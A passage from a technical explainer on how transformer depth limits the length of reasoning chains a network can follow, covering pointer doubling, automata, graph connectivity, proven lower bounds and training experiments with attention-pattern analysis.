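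Sanford and colleagues solve this by dividing each vector into many slots and having each sender write every message into several of them, along with the sender's and recipient's addresses and a flag set to 1. Position 2 then checks the average flag in each slot. An average of 0 means the slot is empty, and an average of 1 means both senders used it, which makes its content useless. If the average is 1/2, exactly one sender used the slot, and position 2 can recover the message by doubling the slot's content. The pattern of slots guarantees that every message has at least one slot to itself. Position 2 then discards any messages meant for other recipients.

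These copies take up a lot of width. If each machine has memory for N^0.1 words, where N is the length of the input, the transformer's vectors must be about N^0.4 × log N long. Once the memory reaches N^0.25 words, the vectors are longer than the input. The theorem is then trivial, because a single position could hold the entire input.

Machines can also simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L, but this takes about N² machines because each pair of positions has its own machine to calculate the attention score. Sanford and colleagues use this simulation to derive lower bounds on depth.

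### Connected components

The theorem lets Sanford and colleagues convert existing massively parallel algorithms into transformers. Their main example is finding the connected components of an undirected graph, which are the groups of nodes that paths join together. The *diameter* of a component is the largest distance between any two of its nodes, counted in edges along the shortest path. When converted to a transformer, a 2022 algorithm by Sam Coy and Artur Czumaj finds the components in O(log D) layers if each has diameter at most D. The input is a list of edges, the vectors can be as short as any fixed small power of N, and the number of heads grows only as log log N. Related algorithms by Coy and Czumaj give transformers of similar depth that construct spanning forests, which connect the nodes of each component using as few edges as possible.

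If every node could add a direct link to each neighbour of its neighbours in each round, all distances would halve each time. After about log₂ D rounds, every node would be directly linked to every other node in its component, which is why the depth might grow with log D. In practice, a node could soon have more links than its machine can store, so an algorithm also has to stay within the memory limit.

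The depth therefore depends on the diameter and not directly on the number of nodes. A graph with a million nodes might have a diameter of 16, for which log₂ D is 4. If the same nodes form a single path, log₂ D is about 20. The theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies these numbers, so we can't use it to determine whether 28 layers are enough for a particular graph.

Like pointer doubling, this result relies on attention's ability to read from anywhere in the input. Graph neural networks, by contrast, pass messages only along the edges of the graph. Sanford and colleagues cite a result that the depth of these networks must grow as a power of N on a closely related problem, unless their vectors are very long.

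### Shortcuts for automata

Doubling also works for machines that change state as they read. A *finite automaton* has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. Reading T symbols one at a time takes T steps, each dependent on the one before. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers can compute the state after every symbol.

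Liu and colleagues have each position store what a symbol does to every possible state. If it stored only a state, it would have to wait for the state of the position before it. For example, a lift might serve floors 1 to 3 and ignore commands to go further up or down. Each command can be written as a list of the floors where the lift ends up if it starts on floor 1, 2 or 3, in that order. "Up" is [2 3 3] and "down" is [1 1 2].

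Suppose the commands are up, down, down, up. Layer 1 combines neighbouring commands, so up followed by down becomes [1 2 2], and down followed by up becomes [2 2 3]. Layer 2 applies the second list to the results of the first, which gives [2 2 2], so the lift ends on floor 2 wherever it started.

In general, layer l combines the list at each position with the one 2^(l−1) places earlier, a method that Daniel Hillis and Guy Steele described for parallel computers in 1986. The distance depends only on the layer, so the network doesn't need extra layers to compute addresses. For an automaton with Q states, each vector has 2Q + 2 entries. The combined list is the same length as the list for a single symbol, so longer sequences don't require longer vectors.

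Liu and colleagues proved that *solvable* automata, which contain no group like A5, need only a constant number of layers. Their proof breaks these automata down into counters and simple memory units. For non-solvable automata, constant depth is impossible unless TC0 = NC1, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Constant depth isn't always better than doubling, though. The bound for solvable automata grows as Q² log Q, and the length of the vectors can grow exponentially with Q. For five states, Q² log₂ Q is about 58 before any constant factor, while ⌈log₂ T⌉ is 18 for a sequence of 262,144 symbols. Doubling may therefore take fewer layers at any length that occurs in practice. Some automata still have much shallower constant-depth solutions. The lift needs only two layers for any number of floors and commands, if the network may use a non-standard pooling operation, because it's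 enough to find when the lift last reached the top or bottom.

### Log-depth transformers without special assumptions

Unlike an ordinary transformer, Liu and colleagues' construction has weights that depend on the sequence length, requires a particular encoding of positions, and leaves out the residual connections that add each layer's output to its input. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed these assumptions for *regular languages*, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. They used *looped* transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly, with the number of repetitions growing with the logarithm of the input length. A single set of weights then works for inputs of every length.

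The network multiplies the effects of the symbols in pairs, following a binary tree. Every position starts out active. In each round, every second active position combines its result with that of the active position before it, and then the others become inactive. If the number of symbols isn't a power of two, some results have no partner, and the last position in the string collects them.

Ordinary residual connections require extra layers, because a layer can only add to a vector and an old result stays there until a later layer subtracts it. The looped network also has to compute which positions are active by counting them and calculating a remainder, which takes most of the layers in the loop. It uses eight layers per doubling and nine more at the end. If each layer may have its own weights, as in ordinary language models, the network does not need this count, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers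 are enough for a string of length n.

By this formula, the construction handles strings of up to 64 symbols with 32 layers and up to 262,144 with 80 layers, the depth of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's introduction gives about 107 and 440,000 because its calculation doesn't round the logarithm up. These limits apply only to this construction, and a better one might handle longer strings with the same number of layers.

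### Connectivity by repeated squaring

Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer for connectivity in directed graphs, where edges can be followed in only one direction. The input is a table with an entry for every ordered pair of nodes, which is 1 if an edge leads from the first to the second.

The network repeatedly doubles the length of the paths it can detect. For example, node i reaches node j in at most eight steps if i reaches some node k in at most four steps and k reaches j in at most four. One layer checks both conditions at a separate token for every triple (i, k, j). In the next layer, the token for the pair (i, j) averages the results over all k, and an average above zero means that such a path exists. Each doubling takes two layers. With the layers for setup and for reading out the answer, the total is 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for a graph with n nodes.

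Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion, which they describe as practically unbounded. The number of tokens sets a much lower limit. For n nodes, the triples need n³ padding tokens, which is about 2.1 million for 128 nodes and roughly 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. A prompt of 256,000 tokens has room for only 63 nodes, and 30 layers are enough for those. Some of the network's heads have no causal mask, so a standard text-generating model couldn't run it as it stands.

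The limits in the previous section apply when the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Constructions of logarithmic depth are consistent with those limits because they add a few layers each time the input doubles in length.

### Combining steps before the start is known

All these constructions work only if the network can combine steps from the middle of a chain before it has the chain's starting point. In the pointer example, position 9 finds its four-hop jump without information about position 20. The lists for the lift cover every floor it might start from, and the connectivity network calculates paths between all pairs of nodes before it uses the pair in the question.

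Merrill and Sabharwal express this condition in terms of *associative* operations, where grouping doesn't matter, so (a ∘ b) ∘ c equals a ∘ (b ∘ c). If b layers can combine two items with such an operation, on the order of b log n layers can combine n items. Applying one function after another is always associative, and each step of a process can be treated as a function from the current state to the next, so doubling could in principle apply to any step-by-step process.

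In practice, the size of the combined result limits this. A jump from one position to another is a single address, however many hops it covers. For an automaton, the combined result needs one entry per state, which is manageable for the lift's three floors. A program with 30 bits of memory has 2³⁰ possible states, so its combined result would need about a billion entries, even though running the program from one known state requires only 30 bits at each step.

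Merrill and Sabharwal's result covers products of n matrices drawn from a fixed finite set, such as 3 × 3 matrices of zeros and ones under Boolean multiplication. If the entries can be arbitrary integers, or if the matrices grow with n, it's unclear whether a transformer of logarithmic depth can do even the individual multiplications.

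## Which chains still need many layers or a wide network?

Pointer doubling follows k hops in about log₂ k + 2 layers. Other methods probably can't do much better, although the proof of this depends on a conjecture. Doubling can't shorten some other chains. For one of them, Chen and colleagues proved without any conjecture that L layers aren't enough for L steps.

### Is doubling close to the best possible method?

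The evidence comes from massively parallel computation, in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. The *one-versus-two-cycles conjecture* states that machines need on the order of log N rounds to distinguish a single cycle through N nodes from two separate cycles of N/2 nodes each, if each machine's memory is smaller than the input by some fixed power of N. Sanford and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to make progress on connectivity in sparse graphs, and that all known protocols with this much memory seem to need that many rounds.

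The two cases look the same locally, because every node has two neighbours in both. A machine can't distinguish them until it has information about roughly N/4 nodes in each direction. Doubling reaches that far in about log₂ N rounds, and the conjecture implies that no method is substantially faster.

If the edges have a direction, pointer chasing can distinguish one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes. After following N/2 pointers from any node, you are back where you started if there are two cycles, and on the opposite side if there is one. A very fast method for long pointer chains would therefore also be a very fast way to distinguish the two cases.

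Machines can simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L, so a transformer that solved certain tasks in too few layers would contradict the conjecture. Sanford and colleagues concluded that, if the conjecture is true, a transformer with a causal mask needs on the order of log k layers for the k-hop task. This holds when k grows as a fixed power of the prompt length N, up to √N, and the vector length times the number of heads grows no faster than k raised to some fixed power below 1. By a similar argument, graph connectivity needs on the order of log D layers if the components have diameters up to D. Both bounds match the known constructions up to a constant factor, so a method that needs, for example, half as many layers as doubling could still exist.

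### Why the bounds need a limit on width

With enough width, a single layer of attention could copy the whole prompt to the last position, and the MLP could then compute the answer. Each position would write its token into its own slot of a long vector and leave the other slots at zero. The last position would average these vectors and multiply the result by the number of tokens. A vector with 4,096 entries has room for a prompt of 4,096 tokens from a small alphabet.

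A real network's MLP is small and can compute only a little at each layer, so the network could need many layers even if its vectors had room for the whole prompt. The lower bounds still apply, since they hold even for networks whose MLPs can compute any function.

Real networks are wide compared with what these bounds assume. For a prompt of a million tokens, Sanford and colleagues' result covers chains of up to about 1,000 hops, and it applies only if the vector length times the number of heads is well below 1,000. A model with 4,096 entries per vector exceeds that limit even with a single head, so the result doesn't give a minimum number of layers for it.

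### A task that needs one layer per step

Suppose a prompt lists who stands in for each manager in each week of the year, then each employee's manager, then the name Ana, and finally the number 12. The task is to find who stands in for Ana's manager in week 12.

Without the weeks, two layers would be enough. In layer 1, the entry "Ana's manager is Bo" retrieves Bo's stand-in, and the last position reads the name Ana. In layer 2, the last position attends to Ana's entry and copies the stand-in.

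This shortcut fails with the weeks because the week comes at the end of the prompt, where the causal mask hides it from Ana's entry. The entry would have to store a name for each of the 52 weeks. If its vector has room for only one name, the last position has to do the look-ups itself. It reads "Ana" in layer 1, finds Bo in layer 2 and finds Bo's stand-in for week 12 in layer 3.

Chen and colleagues generalised this to *L-step sequential function composition*. The prompt contains a starting value z₀, functions z₁ to z_L, and a query made up of the parts w₁ to w_{L−1}. The task is to compute

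- i₁ = z₁(z₀),
- i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁),
- and so on, up to i_L = z_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1}).

In the example, L is 2, z₀ is Ana, z₁ gives the manager, z₂ gives the stand-in and w₁ is week 12. The prompt lists the functions as tables, from z_L to z₁, with one token per entry. The starting value follows, then the whole query as a single token. Each step after the first needs its own part of the query, so the number of possibilities multiplies. To skip ahead through three tables with 52 options each, an entry would have to store 52³ = 140,608 names.

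The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, which use a causal mask. With L layers, such a transformer can't solve the L-step task if H × d × p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, the last position can make one look-up per layer, so the network needs only a constant number of heads and vectors whose dimension grows as a power of log n. Removing one of those layers means the width has to grow as a power of n.

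The mask causes the difficulty. An *encoder*, such as Google's BERT, is a transformer without a mask, so its first layer can pass the query to every position. Each table entry then has only one possible successor, and doubling works again. Chen and colleagues give a construction with at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers, which is 13 for 64 steps, compared with 65 for the decoder.

Prompt order matters for the same reason. If the query came first, a decoder could use doubling too. Every table entry could attend to the query, and each look-up would lead to an earlier part of the prompt because the tables run from z_L down to z₁.

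### How the proof works

Suppose the model has one layer and must apply one function. The prompt contains a table, a starting value and a final position that has to give the answer. The final position has not yet read the starting value when it reads from the table, so what it receives from the table can't depend on that value. It receives at most 2 × H × d × p bits from the table, because each head delivers a weighted sum and the total weight needed to scale it.

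A table with 1,000 entries, each a number from 1 to 1,000, takes about 10,000 bits to store. If the final position receives fewer bits than that, two different tables must produce the same message. If the starting value points to an entry where those tables differ, the network gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one. The position that holds the starting value can find the right answer in this layer, but the final position can't read it until the next one.

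For L layers, the proof uses Chen and colleagues' model, in which players exchange one round of messages per layer. The L-step task has L + 2 players, one for each function, one for the starting value and one for the query. In each round, every player sends everything it has learned to all the players before it in the prompt, and each of them replies with at most 2 × H × d × p bits per token held by the player receiving the reply. The earlier players then forget what the later ones sent, because a causal mask prevents earlier positions from storing anything about later text.

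The proof goes round by round, tracking a set of tables that produce the same replies. The set starts with all possible tables. Because the replies are limited in size, only so many different replies are possible, and at least one fits a large share of the tables. The proof keeps those tables and discards the rest. In the next round, the later players still can't tell the remaining tables apart, so they can't request the right entry, and the same counting applies to the next function. The functions in the prompt differ enormously in size, with z_L by far the largest, so replies to the players with small inputs reveal only a tiny part of the big tables.

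After L rounds, the player with the query has received the same messages for many possible versions of z_L. Two of these versions differ in an entry that the query could select, so the player's answer is wrong for one of them.

The argument depends on the players' forgetting, so it doesn't carry over to encoders. Chen and colleagues also explain why a similar bound for encoders would be very hard to prove. An 18-layer encoder can simulate a depth-3 circuit of *symmetric gates*, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. A proof that 18-layer encoders need a width of at least n^ε for some task would therefore imply that depth-3 circuits need at least n^(1+ε/2) wires, up to a constant factor. Complexity theorists have no non-trivial bound of this kind even for circuits with a number of wires proportional to n.

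### The theorem at ordinary prompt lengths

The exponent 2^(−4L) shrinks by a factor of 16 with each layer, from 1/16 for one layer to 1/256 for two. For a prompt of a million tokens, the theorem therefore applies only to one-layer networks with a width of at most 2.4 bits and two-layer networks with a width of at most 1.06 bits. A network needs 20 bits to store the address of one of a million positions, so the theorem doesn't constrain any actual model at this length.

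Lengthening the prompt does little to make the bound apply. By the theorem's formula, even a two-layer network just wide enough to store one address would need a prompt whose length is a number with almost 900 digits. Deeper and wider models would need even longer prompts. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* presents the bound as an illustration of a mechanism, not as a prediction about its own experiments.

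The true limit may be much stricter than the formula. For one layer, the counting argument above shows that the network has to be wide enough to receive almost an entire table. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) cites a similar bound, in which a single attention layer needs a width on the order of n log n to apply two functions in a row. With a million entries, that is around 20 million bits, while Chen and colleagues' general formula gives 2.4. It is still unknown how wide a network with several layers has to be.

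It is also unclear how far the theorem extends to simpler chains. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that the functions in Chen and colleagues' task take two arguments, and that nobody seems to have proved such a bound for plain k-hop questions. The paper's own lower bound holds only for transformers with restricted attention patterns. More generally, according to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), it is an open conjecture in circuit theory that the depth needed to compose functions grows in proportion to their number. Doubling shows that attention layers don't need this proportional growth when a position can store the combined jump in a short vector.

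### Pointer chasing with two people

For some other architectures, researchers have proved limits on plain k-hop chains without assuming any conjecture. These proofs build on an older problem in which two people, Alice and Bob, each hold a table of n pointers. They follow the pointers for k steps from a fixed entry in Alice's table, which points to an entry in Bob's, which points to an entry in Alice's, and so on.

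If Alice and Bob take k turns, they can announce the next pointer on each turn, which takes about k log₂ n bits in total. For a million pointers and ten steps, that is about 200 bits. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024) proved in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* that with one turn fewer, Alice and Bob need at least on the order of n/k + k bits, or roughly 100,000 in this example.

A known protocol comes close to this bound. Before they start, Alice and Bob each send about 10n/k randomly chosen entries of their tables. The chain will almost certainly pass through one of these entries, which saves them a turn. They have to send so many because neither can predict which entry the chain will reach.

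More turns don't help much either. In *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*, Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) showed that Alice and Bob need on the order of k log(n/k) bits even with unlimited turns, so announcing one pointer at a time is close to optimal. They also found that limiting a protocol to k − 1 turns adds many bits only for fairly short chains. Once k is larger than about √n, such a protocol needs only slightly more bits than one with unlimited turns.

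### Recurrent networks and cheaper attention

Sanford and colleagues applied a version of this puzzle with more than two players to networks without full attention. *Recurrent networks* process a text from left to right and keep a running summary of fixed size, called the state. *State-space models* such as Mamba are recurrent networks with a simplified update rule for faster training. *Kernel attention* avoids comparing every pair of positions by approximating attention scores with m′ features per position. *Sparse attention* lets each position attend to only some others. In Longformer, these are the w nearest positions on either side and every g-th token in the text.

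All of these chains need at least k layers for k hops unless the network is very wide. In the table, N is the prompt length, m is the vector length, H is the number of heads and p is the precision. The widths leave out constant factors.

| Network | Needs at least | Unless this quantity is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention with causal mask | order of log k layers, if the cycles conjecture holds | m × H is close to k or larger |
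| Recurrent network, including Mamba | k layers | state of N/k⁶ bits |
| Kernel attention | k layers | m × m′ × H × p reaches N/k⁶ |
| Sparse attention (Longformer) | k layers | (w + N/(gk)) × m × H × p reaches N/k² |
| One full-attention layer with written steps | k written tokens | m × H × p reaches N/k⁶ |

Full attention can follow chains in fewer layers because all N positions look up their pointers at the same time and keep the results. A recurrent network reads each entry before it has any information about whether the chain will need it, and its state is too small to store every entry. The single layer in the last row has no later layers in which to combine its jumps, so it has to make the hops one at a time. On Chen and colleagues' task, it needs about one token per step, and that many tokens are enough for a narrow network.

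The bounds in the last four rows don't depend on a conjecture, but they too are weak at realistic sizes. For a million tokens, N/k⁶ is about 1,400 when k is 3 and only 1 when k is 10, so at ten hops almost any recurrent network has a large enough state to meet the bound.

One layer can be enough for a recurrent network if the prompt gives the starting value first and then the tables in the order the chain uses them. The network stores the current value and replaces it when it reads the matching entry. State-space models can't do this in one layer, because their update only multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector. The matrix and the vector depend on the current input but not on the state, so the update can't check whether an entry matches the stored value.

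*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a state-space model with K + 1 layers can apply K functions in a row with a state of a single number. It also proves that a model with L layers that applies L + 3 functions needs a state of d numbers with p bits each, where d² × p is at least on the order of N/L³ and N is here the number of entries in each table. For ten layers and a million entries, N/L³ is 1,000, which a state of eight 16-bit numbers is enough to reach, since 8² × 16 = 1,024. This theorem, too, therefore shows how the required state grows rather than setting a limit on existing models.

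Zubić and colleagues found that their proof still applies if such a model writes its intermediate steps after reading the whole input, because by then it has only a summary of the tables. But if the model may write a token after each input token, one layer can apply any number of functions. Each written token feeds the result of a comparison back into the network before the next entry arrives.

Many recent language models, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, combine layers of full attention with layers of *linear attention*, which takes less compute and works like a recurrent network. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) extended Chen and colleagues' proof to these hybrids. They showed that L − 1 layers of full attention, each followed by 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention, can't solve the L-step task if the network is narrow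 enough. For two steps, one full layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails, while three full layers succeed.

The required width is even smaller than before, at most n^(1/1024) for two steps, and Ye and colleagues say that the practical implications need testing. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* proposes a block designed to make several hops as an alternative to adding linear layers. The block applies m functions in a row with one head and vectors of length 4m + 7.

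### How to tell which chains compress

Doubling works if a short description can capture what the next j steps do to any starting value, however large j gets. Chen and colleagues' task also requires that the position storing the description can read everything the steps depend on. If the description grows with every step, the network can skip only a few steps at a time.

| Chain | What a position must store to skip j steps | Layers with full attention |
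|---|---|---|
| Running total | one number | constant |
| Pointers to earlier positions | one address | order of log k |
| Automaton with Q states | a list of Q states | at most order of log of the length |
| Each step needs one of q values given at the end of the prompt | qʲ results | about one per step, if the network is narrow |
| Arbitrary program with b bits of memory | a list of 2ᵇ states | about one per step, if there is no shortcut |

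The running total could be any of a billion numbers, but "add 57" is enough to describe the effect of a whole stretch of the list. This is why it makes sense to count the bits in the description rather than the possible states.

For the fourth row, the limit depends on the network's width. If a name takes 10 bits, a vector of 65,536 bits can hold 6,553 names. In the manager example, an entry could therefore hold a name for each of the 52² = 2,704 combinations of two unknown weeks, but not for every combination of three. A network of this width might skip two steps at a time, which would remove a fixed share of the layers but not make their number logarithmic in the number of steps. This is an estimate and not a lower bound, because the network could also spread the candidates over several positions.

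The constructions in the previous section prove the claims in the first three rows. The evidence for the last two is weaker. Chen and colleagues' theorem supports the fourth, but only for prompts longer than anyone will ever use. The fifth assumes that no shortcut exists, and shortcuts are difficult to rule out for a particular program.

Reordering the prompt can also change which row a chain belongs to. If the values that the steps need come before the tables, every entry can read them and has a single successor, so a chain in the fourth row moves to the second.

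## How does the solvable path length grow with layers in trained networks?

Pointer doubling proves that, with the right weights, a few layers can follow a long chain. To test whether training finds such weights, researchers train small transformers of several depths from scratch and record the longest chain each one can follow. They use artificial tasks because unlimited fresh examples rule out memorised answers and because the number of dependent steps in each example is known exactly.

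### Pointer chains

Sanford and colleagues trained networks with two to six layers on the k-hop induction heads task. Each input began with a number k from 0 to 16, followed by 99 random letters from a four-letter alphabet, with no letter twice in a row. The network had to give the k-hop answer at every position. Each network was therefore trained on every value of k and had to read k from the prompt, whereas the theoretical construction builds k into the weights.

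The networks had a causal mask, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Sanford and colleagues trained each one on 3.2 million fresh sequences, then tested it on 100 new ones for each k, counting only positions where the chain doesn't run off the start of the text.

| Layers | Parameters | Longest chain with small error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413,000 | 1 hop |
| 3 | 612,000 | 2 hops |
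| 4 | 810,000 | 4 hops |
| 5 | 1,008,000 | 8 hops |
| 6 | 1,207,000 | 16 hops |

Each extra layer doubled the length of the longest chain the trained networks could solve, as in the construction, and error rose sharply beyond that length. The three-layer network got less than 1% of letters wrong on chains of one or two hops, but its error rose quickly on longer chains. The two-layer network got at least 10% of letters wrong on every chain longer than one hop.

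The table can't show the longest chain the six-layer network can solve, because the longest chain in training was 16 hops. The sequences also had little room for longer chains. In random text of this kind, a hop goes back three positions on average, so 16 hops cover about 48 letters and 32 would cover about 96 of the 99.

Two features of the set-up made the task easier. Each position's vector had 128 numbers, more than the 100 tokens in the prompt, so one position could collect much of the text. The alphabet also had only four letters, which makes partial guessing more successful. On 16 hops, the four-layer network got 39% of the letters right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Sanford and colleagues attribute such partial successes to these two features rather than to pointer chasing.

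They also doubled both the number of heads and the length of the vectors, which improved accuracy about as much as adding one layer but required more parameters. The wider five-layer network has 4.0 million parameters, compared with 1.2 million for the narrower six-layer network.

### Products of permutations

He and colleagues trained networks with two, four and eight layers on the A5 word problem. During training, the networks had to predict the product of all the elements so far at every position, so they got feedback on each step and not only on the final answer. He and colleagues define a network's *tracked prefix* as the length of the longest prefix in which its accuracy is at least 90% at every position.

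Two-layer networks tracked a prefix of about 8 elements, four-layer networks about 30 and eight-layer networks about 110. Longer inputs didn't raise the two-layer and four-layer figures, so those figures reflect how far one forward pass gets, not a fixed share of the input. The table compares the prefix lengths with three growth rules, each scaled to start at 8.

| Layers | Measured | Proportional to depth | Proportional to the square of depth | Doubling with each layer |
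|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 | 110 | 32 | 128 | 512 |

The prefix grew by a factor of 3.75 when depth doubled from two to four layers, and by 3.67 when it doubled again to eight. A square law would give a factor of 4 each time, so the prefix grew roughly as the square of the depth, or about 2L². Doubling the prefix with each added layer would also give a factor of 4 between two and four layers, so only the eight-layer networks distinguish the two patterns. They covered less than a quarter of the 512 elements that doubling with each layer predicts.

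The inputs were too short to confirm a prefix of 512. He and colleagues base their comparison on lengths up to 128, because at 256 their training budget was too small even for groups whose product is just a sum. A network that doubled its reach with each layer would still have tracked all 128 elements, but the eight-layer networks stopped at about 110. Some of that shortfall may come from training. At length 64, the eight-layer networks got the final product right 88.6% of the time, just below the threshold for the tracked prefix, even though they tracked well past 64 elements on longer inputs.

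The networks needed feedback at every position. When He and colleagues trained on the final answer alone, the networks did no better than guessing on any group or at any sequence length they tried, the shortest being eight elements. They failed even on the cyclic group with 60 elements, where multiplying means adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 60. The tracked prefixes therefore reflect training with unusually helpful feedback.

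Networks can also fail for reasons other than too little depth. On one solvable group of 60 elements, for which a constant number of layers is enough, four-layer networks almost always narrowed the product down to the correct four candidates, but they did no better than chance among those four, picking the right one a quarter of the time.

### Deeper networks on the same group

Merrill and Sabharwal ran a larger experiment on A5, which they use as a standard example of a hard regular language. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers, in steps of three, on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 elements, again with the running product as the target at every position. For each depth, they took the best of several training runs and recorded the last position where the network was at least 95% accurate.

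The results lay close to a straight line when they plotted depth against the logarithm of this length n:

depth = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

The line accounts for 93% of the variation (r² = 0.93). Along it, the reachable length doubles with every 4.8 extra layers, from about 23 elements at 6 layers to 55 at 12 and 313 at 24.

The trained networks came close to the better of the paper's two constructions, which needs four layers per doubling of path length. They were still far from the one layer per doubling that Liu and colleagues achieve under special assumptions.

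Merrill and Sabharwal also held the depth at six layers and varied the length of the vectors from 128 to 1,024 numbers. Here the length was a straight-line function of the logarithm of the width w:

n = 7.2 × log₂ w − 41.7

Each doubling of the width let the network handle about seven more elements, regardless of how many it could already handle. If this trend held far beyond the four widths tested, a six-layer network would need vectors of about 2⁴⁹ numbers to reach the 313 elements that 24 layers handle. Nobody could run such a network, so the figure only illustrates how differently the solvable length scales with width and depth.

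The two A5 experiments found different path lengths for the same depth. For eight layers, Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line gives about 31 elements, while He and colleagues measured 110 with vectors of the same length and far fewer training sequences. Part of the gap may come from the stricter accuracy threshold and from training on sequences of up to 1,024 elements, but neither experiment isolates the cause. The measured path length depends on how the network is trained as well as on its number of layers.

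The two results also seem to differ in the form of the growth, one exponential and the other roughly quadratic, but both forms give similar total growth between 6 and 24 layers. The fitted exponential grows by a factor of 13.5, and a power law with an exponent of 1.9, which the tracked prefixes suggest, grows by a factor of 13.9. The curves differ mainly in the middle of the range. At 12 layers, the exponential gives about 55 elements and the power law about 87. The exponential's r² of 0.93 shows that it fits well, but not that a power law would fit worse.

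Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that logarithmic depth is both necessary and sufficient for learning hard regular languages. Their results directly support sufficiency, but their experiments can't establish necessity because they test only some of the possible ways to train a network. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the experiments as indicating only that depth might have to grow logarithmically for training to succeed on certain automata.

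### Looking for doubling in the attention patterns

Accuracy alone can't establish which algorithm a network learned. Any algorithm that follows pointers in the k-hop task has to read from particular positions, so a simple way to investigate is to inspect the attention weights, which record where each position reads from.

Sanford and colleagues compared the attention weights with the true positions one hop away, two hops away and so on. In their six-layer network, on a 16-hop input, one head in layer 1 attends to the preceding token. The table compares the heads they displayed from the later layers with the doubling construction.

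| Layer | Doubling construction reads from | Displayed head reads from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hop away | 1 hop away |
| 3 | 1 hop away | 1 hop away |
| 4 | 2 hops away | 2 hops away |
| 5 | 4 hops away | 3 hops away |
| 6 | 8 hops away | 8 hops away |

Four of the five match, but the exception shows that the displayed heads aren't the whole mechanism. After layer 4, a position has addresses at most four hops away, so a layer 5 head that reads from three hops away can retrieve an address at most seven hops away. Layer 6 needs an address eight hops away, which another of the four heads in layer 5 presumably supplies.

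Sanford and colleagues also scored how similar each head's attention weights were to each hop distance, averaged over ten sequences. The heads of successful networks matched one distance strongly and consistently. In the four-layer network on four hops, layers 2 and 3 read from one hop away, together giving two-hop addresses that layer 4 uses to get four hops. On 16 hops, where the same network fails, one head in layer 2 still finds the first hop, but no head in the deeper layers matches any distance well.

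The heads also attend to different positions for different questions. One head in the last layer of the six-layer network reads from one, three, five or seven hops away, depending on k. This makes sense if the earlier layers prepare jumps of several lengths and the last layer combines them to get the right total.

The same method showed that training can also find solutions other than doubling. With just 1,000 training sequences, most of the networks memorised them and failed on new ones. The six-layer network, however, learned three hops by reading from one hop away in each of layers 4, 5 and 6. The four-layer network had only two such layers and could do two hops but not three. With 3,000 sequences, accuracy was close to that with unlimited data.

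Attention weights show where information could come from, but not what the network does with it. Sanford and colleagues didn't change the weights to test whether the answer depends on them, so their evidence is only a close correlation.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Each position in the k-hop task has exactly one successor, but nodes in most graphs have several, so finding a path requires searching. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers the edges of a directed acyclic graph in random order, along with a start node and a goal node. The transformers had to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal in one forward pass.

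An example's difficulty is measured by its *look-ahead*, the number of steps the network must search to tell the right first move from the wrong ones. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, searching two steps is enough, so the look-ahead is 2. In general, the look-ahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter.

Their main network had six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask, so every position could read from every other. It trained on 883 million generated graphs of up to 41 nodes. Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating these graphs:

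- The *naive* distribution places the nodes in a row and draws random edges that all point to the right, with at most four edges into any node. Most of these graphs have a look-ahead of 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer.
- The *star* distribution puts the start node at the centre of several separate chains of equal length, with the goal at the end of one of them.
- The *balanced* distribution generates graphs for a chosen look-ahead, makes all look-aheads equally common, and removes patterns that would let a network guess the answer without searching.

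The choice of training graphs mattered a great deal. The network trained on naive graphs did badly at larger look-aheads, even those such as 5 that appeared in its training data, because they appeared too rarely. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs and worse on naive ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types, with look-aheads of up to 20. That is the maximum for 41 nodes, which are all used by a start node and two branches of 20.

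Six layers can't cover 20 steps at one edge per layer. Even searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at once would cover only about 12. Saparov and colleagues propose that the network instead learned *path merging*. Each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it within some number of steps. In each layer, the token attends to a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. If node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, one layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. The sets can double in size with each layer, so path merging is the counterpart of pointer doubling for graphs with branches.

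Storing a set of nodes takes more space than storing a pointer. A pointer is a single address, but a set needs one bit for every node in the graph, so a 41-node graph needs 41 bits and a 1,000-node graph needs 1,000.

### How to find an algorithm without guessing it first

To test their hypothesis, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs the computation for one input at a time:

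1. They run the network normally and record all its attention weights.
2. In the last layer, they change one weight at a time, either to zero or to the largest weight in its row, and mark the weights whose change makes the network clearly less confident in its answer.
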